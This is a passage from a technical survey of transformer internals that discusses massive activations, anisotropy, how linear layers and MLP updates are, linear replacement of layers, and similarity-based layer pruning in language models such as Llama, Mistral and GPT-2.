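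CKA is unaffected by sign and rotation, which may matter even more. In Llama 3.1 8B, neighbouring updates have an average CKA of 0.81, although their average cosine is negative in the layers where correction occurs. A high CKA means only that passages with similar updates at one layer also have similar updates at the next, so the updates at the two layers can still point in opposite or unrelated directions. This would also explain the low values in untrained networks, where random weights send updates in unrelated directions but largely preserve the similarities between passages.

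A comparison of the two measures fits this explanation. If updates were perpendicular and uncorrelated, CKA would equal the square of the cosine. It would therefore be lower than the cosine and give a higher effective depth. In a separate test on seven models, Gahtan and colleagues found that CKA gave a lower effective depth in every one. For OLMo-2-7B, the effective depth was about 1.2 with CKA and 1.7 with cosine, so its layers preserve the similarities between passages better than they preserve the direction of each state.

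## How a few tokens and coordinates distort the averages

Most of the measurements so far average over tokens, but in many models the tokens' state vectors differ greatly in length. The first token's state can be hundreds of times longer than the others through most of the network, with nearly all of that length in two or three coordinates. The states of ordinary tokens can also share a common direction, which raises the cosine similarity between unrelated tokens.

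### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the median coordinate in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B had a size of 0.2, while the largest had a size of 2,622. They define a massive activation as a value whose size is larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B had at most four of them in a whole text.

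These values nearly always appear in the same places. In LLaMA2-7B they appear at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they appear only on the first token. In Mistral-7B they also appear on other punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and". Their sizes also vary little from text to text. Over 100 texts, the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, each with a standard deviation of about 5.5% of the average.

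Together, those two coordinates give the state a length of about 2,970. If each of the other 4,094 coordinates had size 1, five times the median, they would contribute a length of only 64. Two states with these spikes therefore have a cosine above 0.999, whatever their other coordinates are.

The trained model depends on these constants. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set two of them to zero in LLaMA2-13B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 4.88.

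### Rise, plateau and fall

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the spikes through Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of the second layer adds the spike and the MLP of layer 31, the second-to-last, adds its negative. In between, each sublayer's contribution to the spike's coordinates is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, so the skip path carries the spike along almost unchanged. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports this account. Without skip connections, massive activations still formed in early layers but mostly did not reach later ones.

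For the first token, then, r is enormous at one early layer, close to 0 through the middle layers, and close to 1 near the end, where c is close to −1. The update can cancel the state this precisely because the state is so predictable. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once the spike had formed, the first token's state kept nearly the same length and direction across the middle layers and across different inputs. This stability probably also explains why the states of some tokens in Pythia-410m, mostly first tokens, stopped changing direction early.

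The rise comes from the way current MLPs work. They compute two linear functions of the normalised input, pass one through a gate, and multiply the results. The gate leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sets large negative ones close to zero. If it left every number unchanged, each output coordinate would be a quadratic function of the input. For the coordinates that spike, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a single direction s dominates this function:

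$$f_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot \tilde h)^2$$

Here h̃ is the normalised input, and the weights determine λ for each coordinate k. Doubling the input's component along the direction s quadruples the output. The spiking coordinates share nearly the same s, so they rise together in fixed proportions.

The first token reaches this direction because it can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary tokens produced a spike when placed first but rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

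Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this explanation. The assumption about the gate held approximately in only one of their six models. They found instead that a single input coordinate triggers the spike. In one example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 for the first token and between about −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. When they gave the MLP random inputs, moving the largest value into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, while moving it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They proved that as the value x in one coordinate grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In both explanations, the output therefore grows quadratically along a fixed direction, but the second does not require every gate to be open.

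A trained model may rely on its spikes even though a different design would never have developed them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Design | Largest value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Pre-norm without weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Sublayer outputs normalised too | 520 | 9.8 |
| Bounded function instead of Norm | 153 | 10.0 |

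The versions with small spikes predicted text at least as well. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) nevertheless argues that the spikes have a function, because they formed again when small models received a separate, protected channel for their answers. The two results are compatible if pre-norm models use the spike as a constant reference that other designs get another way. Normalisation also matters in GPT-2 Medium, where the first token's length reaches about 3,600. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that this length stayed between about 300 and 500 in a version without LayerNorm.

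### One large shared coordinate

Take the vectors x = (10, 1, 0) and y = (10, 0, 1). Without the first coordinate they are perpendicular. With it, their dot product is 100 and each has a squared length of 101, so

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.990$$

Suppose two vectors have the same value in one coordinate, the size of that value is k times the length of the rest of each vector, and the remaining parts are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between the vectors is then k²/(k² + 1), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.9 for k = 3.

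The vectors could be the states of two unrelated tokens, or one token's state before and after a layer. In the second case, the update (0, −1, 1) replaces everything except the shared coordinate, yet r is only 0.14.

The two vectors may be much less similar when they reach the next sublayer than this cosine suggests, because the learned factors of its normalisation can shrink the shared coordinate. A factor of 0.1 on the first coordinate, with 1 on the others, would turn the two vectors into multiples of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5.

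### Anisotropy

When the states of many tokens share a direction, researchers call them anisotropic. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this with the average cosine between the states of randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the states pointed equally in all directions. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in layer 12, the last.

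Later models can be just as extreme. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages of at least 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3 models. In both families the average rose quickly after the input, stayed high through the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last two. An average of 0.99 means that the part specific to a token is about a tenth as long as the shared part, so an update with r = 0.14 is long enough to replace the token-specific part entirely. The cosine of 0.99 that *Deja Vu* found between consecutive layers of OPT-175B therefore does not rule out large changes in the token-specific part.

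Anisotropy raises the cosine between layers only if the tokens' shared direction is the same in both. If a layer moved all tokens from one common direction to an unrelated one, the cosine between each token's input and output would be low, even though different tokens would still have high cosines with each other at each depth. This is unlikely because the skip path carries a shared component forward until some update removes it.

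Not every model has this problem. On one short sentence, *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) found cosine similarities above 0.90 between the output states of different tokens in the small and medium GPT-2 models, but found the large and XL models close to isotropic.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into each coordinate's contribution. A few coordinates dominated the sum, so an apparent property of the whole space came from a small part of it. The dominant coordinates need not be the ones with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten coordinates that were large for many tokens, and these did not include 1415 or 2533, the coordinates with massive activations.

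A massive activation can also make states look anisotropic when ordinary tokens share no direction. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures both the average cosine between random pairs and the length of the average state divided by the average length of the states. Suppose 511 tokens have states of length 1 in unrelated directions, while the first token's state has length 310. The average cosine is close to 0, but the second measure is 0.38, far above the 0.04 for 512 unrelated states of equal length.

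*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a related lower bound on the share of all squared length that lies along the best single direction. If M is the first token's squared length and R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, this share is at least M/(M + R). For example, if the first token is 100 times as long as each of 511 others, the share is at least 95%, whatever directions the others point in. In the paper's experiment on Llama 3 8B, removing the first layer's MLP update from the start marker kept the marker's length within twice that of other tokens, and the states no longer appeared to collapse onto a few directions in the middle layers.

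*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) analysed 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. In 99.97% of them, the states used fewer directions somewhere in the middle of the network than at either end. This was still true in 91% after the analysis scaled every token's vector to the same length, so one token with a long vector does not account for all such compression.

### How far results move

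The effective-depth study, which used CKA on states averaged over each passage, shows how much these outliers can matter. Gahtan and colleagues measured the length of the first token's state vector relative to the others, then repeated their analysis with several corrections. The last four columns give the percentage by which effective depth fell below the reference for uncorrelated updates, with negative numbers meaning it was above.

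| Model | First token's peak relative length | All tokens | Second token only | Tokens normalised | Top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 24 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 21 | 33 | 42 | 35 |
| Pythia-410M | 42 | 24 | 9 | 38 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | −17 | 42 | 34 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.5 | 31 | 16 | 44 | 38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 41 | 35 | 41 | 36 |

Much of the apparent difference between model families comes from a few long token states. When every state is scaled to the same length, Gemma-3-12B moves from 17% above the reference to 34% below it. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B start at 24% and 41% below the reference, and both are 41% below after scaling. Across all 16 models, the range narrows from between 17% above and 44% below to between 30% and 45% below.

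The start marker affects Llama's CKA result because passages differ in length. The marker's state is identical in every passage, but averaging over a passage divides that state by the number of tokens, so it contributes more to the averages of shorter passages. CKA subtracts the average over passages, which would remove the marker's contribution completely if all passages had the same number of tokens, but leaves the variation caused by length.

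A larger spike does not predict a larger shift. Gemma's spike is far smaller than Llama's, yet its result shifts more, and Gahtan and colleagues do not have a full explanation. The anomaly was absent in a smaller Gemma 3 model with random weights, so it probably develops during training.

### How closely ordinary norms cluster

Without the outliers, norms can be quite uniform. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured their standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, three quarters of the way through seven models, on ten kinds of text:

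| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

A single token can produce the jump in the middle column. If 499 tokens have norm 1 and one has norm 100, the standard deviation of the norms is 369% of their mean.

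*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found even tighter clustering at the last prompt token, between 2.3 and 3.6% in seven models. Independent normally distributed coordinates would give about 1.1% in 4,096 dimensions. Two of the seven models were Gemma models, yet the table lists 53% for Gemma. The prompts are a likely reason for the difference. Guda used 40 short, templated questions, while Aparin and Gaintseva's figure for Gemma ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

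Last tokens probably understate how much length varies among ordinary tokens. Figliolia and Millidge found that lengths varied by tens of percent even among states with nearly the same direction. That variation matters for r, but it is much smaller than a factor of 310.

### Corrections and what they discard

Each common correction also removes something real:

| Correction | What it fixes | What it discards or misses |
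|---|---|---|
| Drop the first token | The largest spike in most models | Misses spikes on punctuation; may discard a real word if the model has no start marker |
| Subtract the mean state | A direction that all tokens share | Discards any constant vector a layer adds; a spike can distort the mean itself |
| Normalise each token | Unequal weight in pooled measures | Discards length and its growth; leaves a shared direction in place |
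| Remove the top principal components | The few directions with the most variation | May discard meaningful differences; the number to remove is a choice |
| Report the median and spread | The pull of rare extremes | Hides rare tokens on which the model may depend |

The "second token only" column in the effective-depth results is a more extreme test than dropping the first token because it also discards the rest of the passage. The second token has almost no preceding context, which may be why results for Pythia-410M and Qwen3.5-27B move in the opposite direction from those for Llama.

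Normalising each token's state seems to lose little information about meaning. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the states. On one sentiment dataset with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% with the full state, 92.4% with its direction alone and 53.4% with its length alone, which is close to guessing. Length still affects the model's predictions. When they pushed states strongly towards a concept, making the states 20% longer cut the resulting rise in perplexity by a factor of about 1.8.

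Removing principal components goes back to work on word embeddings. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 to subtract the mean and then remove the top few components, which mostly encoded word frequency. The components are the directions of greatest variation in the sample, so a different set of texts can change which directions the correction removes.

Normalising each token doesn't change the angle between a layer's input and output, because cosine doesn't depend on length. If researchers compute the cosine for each token before averaging, the first token is only one value among many, so it matters on a ten-token prompt but hardly at all on a long document. A single token can distort the mean relative update size, r, much more. Suppose 499 tokens have r = 0.2 and the first token grows from length 1 to length 100 in the same layer, so that its r is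 about 99. The mean r is then 0.40, twice the typical value, while the median remains 0.2.

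## Why a layer can look linear when its update is not

The high similarity between neighbouring states has led to the stronger claim that transformer layers are almost linear. A linear map multiplies every state by the same fixed matrix, so a stack of linear layers could do no more than a single linear layer. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) looked for the matrix that best predicts each layer's output states from its input states. In models such as GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, this prediction scored about 0.99 out of 1. When they subtracted the input from the output and predicted only the update, the score fell considerably.

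### The linearity score and its lower bound

Let each row of a matrix X be one token's state before a layer, and let the same row of Y be its state afterwards. Subtract the average row from each matrix, and write ‖X‖ for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The linearity score is

$$\text{score} = 1 - \min_{A}\left\lVert \frac{X}{\lVert X\rVert}A - \frac{Y}{\lVert Y\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

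where A can be any square matrix of the right size. The score is the share of the variation in Y that a linear map of X can predict, which statisticians call R². It is 1 if some matrix reproduces Y exactly.

One candidate for A is a multiple of the identity matrix, βI, which only rescales the input. Let s be the cosine similarity between X and Y, treating each matrix as one long vector. The squared error is then β² − 2βs + 1, which is smallest at β = s, where it equals 1 − s². The best matrix does at least as well, so

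$$\text{score} \ge s^2$$

If the update is perpendicular to the input and r times as long, s² is 1/(1 + r²), so with r = 0.1 the score is at least 0.99. The bound holds for any update of that size, however the layer computed it. A layer that added random noise a tenth as long as each state would also score 0.99.

The score of the update itself gives an exact relation. Write Y = X + F, where F holds the centred updates. If a matrix A predicts Y from X, then A − I predicts F with the same error, so

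$$1 - \text{score} = \left(1 - R^2_F\right)\frac{\lVert F\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

where R²_F is the share of the update's variation that a linear map can predict. A short update shrinks the unexplained part before it reaches the score. The table assumes perpendicular updates:

| r | Score if no linear map predicts any of the update | R² of the update when the score is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | About 0 |
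| 0.2 | 0.962 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.99 is therefore strong evidence that a layer is linear when its updates are large, but no evidence when they are small (r = 0.1).

The r in this relation is computed over the whole centred matrix, so it can differ from the typical token's r. If most of each state lies along a direction shared by all tokens, subtracting the average leaves the updates larger relative to what remains, and the bound gets weaker. Massive activations have the opposite effect. Suppose the first token's state in a 512-token text is 310 times as long as each of the others and stays unchanged. Even if the layer replaced the other 511 states with unrelated vectors of the same length, the score would be at least 0.989.

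*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) used the same kind of fit to measure an error for each token. Across 13 models, tokens whose states held more information about the preceding text tended to have smaller errors, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.56. Determiners and punctuation held the most of this information. Because the fit predicts states rather than their updates, a token with a small update gets a small error even if the update is nonlinear. Punctuation tokens with massive activations barely change in the middle layers, so they could account for part of the correlation.

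### Pretraining, fine-tuning and a similarity penalty

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the average score between states gradually fell during pretraining in every model for which they had intermediate versions. Layers may have become more nonlinear, but the score would also fall if their updates simply grew relative to the states.

For fine-tuning, they report scores for the updates instead. They trained seven models on three language-understanding tasks and on predicting which of two answers people prefer. The score rose in all 28 cases, by 0.004 to 0.382. This rise need not conflict with the pretraining trend, which they measured on states, though they describe the contrast as paradoxical. A model's states could become less linearly predictable while its updates became more so.

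Their most surprising result came from a penalty on low cosine similarity between neighbouring layers. They trained small models with 150 and 650 million parameters on simple stories and textbook-like text, adding this term to the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_i\left(1-\cos(h_i,h_{i-1})\right)$$

The penalty pushes neighbouring states together, which should raise the lower bound on the linearity score, yet the layers' scores fell. Razzhigaev and colleagues specify in their conclusion that the scores that fell exclude the residual component, so they measure the linearity of the updates. The bound does not apply to those scores. The two effects are compatible because a layer can make smaller updates that are also harder to predict linearly.

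The model may compensate for its smaller turns with more nonlinear processing, but this suggestion is untested. With the penalty, the larger model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1, and the average grade GPT-4 gave its stories rose from 5.4 to 6.1. It is not known whether the benefit extends to large models trained on ordinary text.

### Measuring the MLPs without the skip path

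Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured the linearity of MLP updates without the skip path. For each MLP in three small models, he fitted a linear map plus a constant from the MLP's normalised input to its update, then computed R² on held-out text. The values varied widely, even between neighbouring layers. In the smallest GPT-2, R² was 0.996 in the third layer, 0.65 in the fourth and 0.22 in the ninth. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and nonlinear function, but R² in their second layers was 0.95 and 0.45, respectively. Each model's profile hardly changed when Whipp replaced Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles. An MLP's linearity therefore seems to depend on what the model learned.

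A high pooled R² can come from a single direction. In GPT-2's third layer, a map with one output direction achieved at least 90% of the full map's R², but R² for the median coordinate of the update was only 0.16. Pooling gives more weight to coordinates that vary more, so the pooled R² can be high when one high-variance coordinate is predicted well, even if hundreds of others are predicted poorly.

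Whipp also put the linear maps into the models in place of single MLPs and measured perplexity:

| Layer | R² | Median R² per coordinate | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, first layer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 52 |
| llama-160m, first layer | 0.96 | 0.68 | 76 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, two layers | 0.04 to 0.07 | Below 0 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

R² measures how well a linear map reproduces a layer's update, but the rise in perplexity from using the map also depends on how heavily later layers use the part it misses. In llama-160m, a map that predicted 96% of the variation in the update nearly tripled perplexity from about 41. In TinyLlama, maps that predicted almost none of the variation raised perplexity from 19.8 by only 15 to 26%.

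This difference matters for *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), which judges linearity mainly by perplexity. Balogh fitted linear maps to MLP updates in six GPT-2 and Pythia models. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one of the 36 MLPs with its linear map raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was less than 4% for an MLP in the middle layers but 513% for the first one. Balogh concludes that most MLP computation is nearly linear. The small increases show that a linear map can replace many of these MLPs with little effect on perplexity, but TinyLlama shows that this can happen even when the map fits the update poorly. Balogh notes that a layer can be approximately linear even if its MLP is highly nonlinear, provided the MLP's update is small relative to the residual stream.

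An average increase in loss can also hide a few tokens for which the nonlinear function matters a great deal. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the median token's prediction loss by 0.003, but 5% of tokens had increases of 0.45 or more. Balogh listed the tokens with the largest average increases and measured them again on other Wikipedia articles. The correlation between the two sets of increases was only 0.04, so the need for nonlinearity depended much more on context than on the token itself.

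An older experiment on BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, suggested that the linear part of an MLP contributes little. In *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*, Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) trained linear maps to imitate the MLPs and found that the middle layers' MLPs were the least linear. When they replaced the MLPs with these maps, starting from the last layer, and fine-tuned the model, accuracy was about the same as when they deleted the MLPs. They concluded that the MLPs' whole benefit comes from their nonlinear part.

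The linear maps may have been far from the best available because they were trained step by step. For GPT-2's second MLP, Whipp found that a linear map reached an R² of only about 0.25 after 3,000 training steps, while solving for the best map exactly gave 0.95. Ordinary training converges very slowly here because a few coordinates vary much more than the rest. Fine-tuning the whole model may also have let other parts compensate for the deleted MLPs.

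### Replacing one layer and then several

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted linear maps from the input of a whole layer to its update rather than its output, so the skip connection did not inflate the result. In Mistral 7B, R² rose from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.58 in the middle and 0.93 in the last. In GPT-2 it was about 0.95 throughout. Even when linear maps work well as replacements for individual layers, replacing several layers at once can fail.

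A low R² need not mean that the layer applies a strongly nonlinear function to each token, because a map that handles each token separately cannot reproduce what attention brings in from other tokens. High values can also mislead, because a map with many inputs can fit even random updates if it is fitted on too few tokens. Salfati fitted Mistral's maps, which have 4,096 input coordinates, on 8,192 tokens. Without a penalty on large weights, such a fit would predict about half the variation of random updates on the same tokens. His penalty must have reduced this effect, since the early layers scored below half, but the middle values are still hard to interpret. He also kept only enough output directions to hold 95% of the update's variation, so GPT-2's values were as high as the method allows.

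Replacing Mistral's last layer with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71 on held-out text. The map had 6.3 million parameters, compared with 218 million in the original layer. Skipping just that layer's MLP raised perplexity more, by 3.05, so the map must have reproduced something useful.

When Salfati replaced five layers in sequence with linear maps, perplexity rose by 151 and R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60. He doesn't name the model used. He reports the result next to the Mistral one, but the starting R² would fit either Mistral or GPT-2. He attributes the failure to the skip path carrying each map's error forward and to the altered states differing from those the later layers normally receive. A linear map can approximate a nonlinear layer well over a narrow range of inputs and poorly outside it.

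Balogh saw the same thing in GPT-2 Medium. Replacing any single MLP in a stretch of 12 middle layers raised perplexity by no more than 2.5%. Replacing all 12 raised it by 246%, whereas compounding the individual increases would give a rise of about a third at most.

Fine-tuning can repair some of this damage. When Balogh replaced the MLPs in four middle layers with linear maps, perplexity rose by 18%, but after fine-tuning it was 10% lower than in the original model. He infers that the original MLPs were harmful, but results from ordinary fine-tuning undermine that inference. Fine-tuning the unmodified model lowered its perplexity by 14.8%, while the linearised model achieved a reduction of only 13.5%, even with further training. A version that could mix the linear maps with the original MLPs achieved a 17.3% reduction, but it kept the nonlinear function. All these gains are on Wikipedia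 text. On passages from novels, the linearised model's perplexity was 39% higher than the original's.

To judge how much a linear map contributes, we can compare it with leaving the layer out. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, made this comparison for attention sublayers and for whole layers. The table gives the average score of Llama-3.1-8B on eight benchmarks, where the original model scores 70.2:

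| Number changed | Attention, linear map | Attention, removed | Whole layer, linear map | Whole layer, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| 8 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 59.3 | 40.2 |
| 12 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 50.4 | 43.9 |
| 16 | 62.5 | 55.2 | Not tested | Not tested |

Replacing up to eight attention sublayers with linear maps gave the same average score as removing them, so a good score after replacement doesn't show that those sublayers were linear. The maps did better than removal when more sublayers were changed, or when whole layers were. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of layers, because Erdogan and colleagues picked those whose outputs a linear map could best predict, while the removal method used cosine similarity.

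A single linear map can also replace several consecutive layers. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali et al., 2025) removes the layers and applies a matrix to the MLP update just before the gap, leaving the skip path intact. The matrix is chosen so that the resulting state matches the state after the removed layers. With a quarter of Llama 2 7B removed, the model kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score without further training. That average overstates how much performance the model kept, because it includes a three-way task on which the original model already scored 33%, no better than guessing. On a task that requires choosing a plausible continuation, accuracy fell from 71% to 59%.

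Fitting a single linear map across all the removed layers avoids the shift in inputs that makes a sequence of separate maps less accurate. The good benchmark result still doesn't show that the removed layers were linear, because the skip path supplies much of the state and the benchmarks may not depend on everything those layers did.

### Separating a token's own contribution

A layer may be nonlinear and still compute most of its update from the token's own state. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, tested this possibility by splitting each transition into two parts:

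$$h_{\text{out}} = T(h) + e$$

T(h) is the layer's output as predicted from the token's own state, and e is the remainder. For each state, Yoo found 64 similar states from other tokens and fitted a linear map from those states to their outputs. The map differs between regions, so T as a whole is nonlinear. Because each state has hundreds of coordinates, many different linear maps fit the 64 examples perfectly. The method therefore tests whether similar states have similar outputs, not whether the layer is linear.

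Yoo fitted T to states, then subtracted the input and compared the predicted update, T(h) − h, with the real one. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction, but the remainder often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the predicted update.

This near-perfect agreement probably does not hold in every layer. In one comparison, the remainder averaged 0.41 times the length of the output state. If that remainder were perpendicular to the predicted update, a cosine of 0.99 between the predicted and actual updates would require a prediction nearly three times as long as the output state. Middle layers usually make much smaller updates. In a layer whose update is about 0.41 times as long as its output, predicting no change would give an error of the same size.

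To test whether the remainder affects predictions, Yoo replaced the real state with T(h), ran the remaining layers and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Larger remainders went with larger changes. The average rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orderings agree perfectly, was between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models, 0.61 and 0.87 in two Mamba models, which have no attention, and only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. In the group of cases with the largest remainders, the correlation for linear maps fell to 0.06.

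Yoo interprets the correlations as a sign that important computation is concentrated in the remainder. A simpler explanation is that replacing a state with a less accurate copy changes the output more, whatever the copy leaves out. Adding random errors of the same length would distinguish between these explanations. The remainder also combines information from other tokens with anything the local maps fail to fit, and Yoo warns that a more flexible type of map would leave a different remainder.

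## Whether a layer that barely turns its input can be removed

A linear map that replaces a layer still approximates the layer's update. Layer pruning deletes the layer entirely, which makes the model smaller and faster. Pruning methods that choose layers by cosine similarity rely on the assumption that removing a layer does little harm if the layer barely turns its input.

### From a small turn to a small loss

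Suppose a layer receives the state h and adds the update f, and let g be the update of the next layer. With both layers in place, the state becomes h + f + g(h + f). Without the first of them, it becomes h + g(h). Deleting that layer therefore takes away

$$f + \bigl[\,g(h+f) - g(h)\,\bigr]$$

Here f is the missing update, and the bracket is the change in the next layer's update, which is now computed from h instead of h + f. If f is small relative to h, the bracket is small too, provided that g has similar values for similar inputs.

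Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) built a pruning method on this reasoning in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They also expected late layers to be safer to delete, because deleting a layer disturbs every layer above it and late layers have fewer above them.

Their method deletes a run of n consecutive layers. For each possible starting layer l, they measure the angle between the state that enters the run and the state that leaves it, as a fraction of 180 degrees:

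$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\bigl(\cos(h_l, h_{l+n})\bigr)$$

A right angle gives a distance of 0.5, and a cosine of 0.99 gives 0.045. The method uses only the last token of each text, since no other token can draw on the whole text. It averages the distances over many texts, deletes the run of layers with the smallest average, and joins the layers on either side. An optional step called healing then fine-tunes the shortened model on up to 328 million tokens of web text.

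Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer separately. Their measure, Block Influence, is one minus the cosine between a layer's input and output, averaged over all tokens in a sample of books:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - \text{mean}\,\cos(h_{\text{in}}, h_{\text{out}})$$

They deleted the layers with the lowest values and did not need to retrain the model. Ranking layers by the ratio of update length to output length, which is close to r, worked nearly as well.

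### How much the models could lose

In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the nine layers with the lowest Block Influence were consecutive, numbers 21 to 29 counting from 0. With those layers removed, the model kept 86% of its average benchmark score. The 13B model kept 92% with 10 of its 40 layers removed.

These percentages, like those in *ReplaceMe*, are inflated because they include points that a model would get by guessing. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the likeliest of four continuations, the 7B model's score fell from 71.3% to 53.0%. It kept 74% of its score but only 61% of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

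Gromov and colleagues tested deeper cuts on MMLU, a large set of four-choice exam questions. Accuracy stayed almost level as they deleted more layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing:

| Models | Share of layers deleted when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45 to 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

They also mapped the angular distance across runs of consecutive layers, using every starting layer and many run lengths. The smallest distances were mostly among the deeper layers, while runs that included the last layer had the largest or nearly the largest distances. The Qwen maps also had patches of high similarity among shallow layers, which may explain why those models collapsed sooner. The maps rescale the distances separately for each run length, so they show which run of a given length turns the state least, but not by how much.

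The maps suggested an even simpler rule: delete the deepest layers except the last, without measuring any angles. In Llama 2 70B, this rule did badly before healing but nearly matched the angle-based method after it. Good results after healing are therefore weak evidence that the angle identified the right layers.

### Which abilities failed first

Removing layers can badly damage a model without lowering its multiple-choice accuracy. The published version of *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2025) deleted nine layers from a copy of Llama 2 7B with compressed weights. MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 43.2% to 43.4%, but perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8.

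Tasks that require the model to write its answer suffered most. On GSM8K maths problems, pruning reduced the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 15.7% to 1.6% and that of the 13B model from 28.9% to 2.4%. Men and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate as the model writes. In a variant, question tokens skip the selected layers but generated tokens pass through all of them, which brought accuracy back to 14.7% and 26.9%. This result fits the skipping tests on Llama 3.1 70B, where late layers had little effect on later tokens. The variant saves computation but not memory, since the model keeps all its layers.

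Errors that accumulate as a model generates text can't explain all the damage from removing layers. When Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama 2 70B, removing any layers lowered scores on both GSM8K and HellaSwag, although HellaSwag doesn't require the model to generate text. Pruning affected MMLU scores about equally whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts.

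### Why the last layer has to stay

If a longer stream alone made layers dispensable, the last layer would be among the easiest to delete. In Llama 2 7B it was not:

| Deleted from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention | 7.65 |
| MLP | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Almost all the damage from removing the last layer came from losing its MLP. Men and colleagues infer that this MLP works with the scoring matrix that converts the state into predictions. Also, no later layer could compensate for its absence. Similarity-based pruning usually spares the last layer anyway, because that layer turns its input a lot.

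### A small turn that matters and a large one that does not

The argument for pruning a layer that barely turns its input fails if a later layer responds strongly to the small change it makes. A layer may also turn the state a long way in coordinates that do not affect the prediction, so a large turn does not show that the layer is needed. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) constructed a three-layer network that has both problems.

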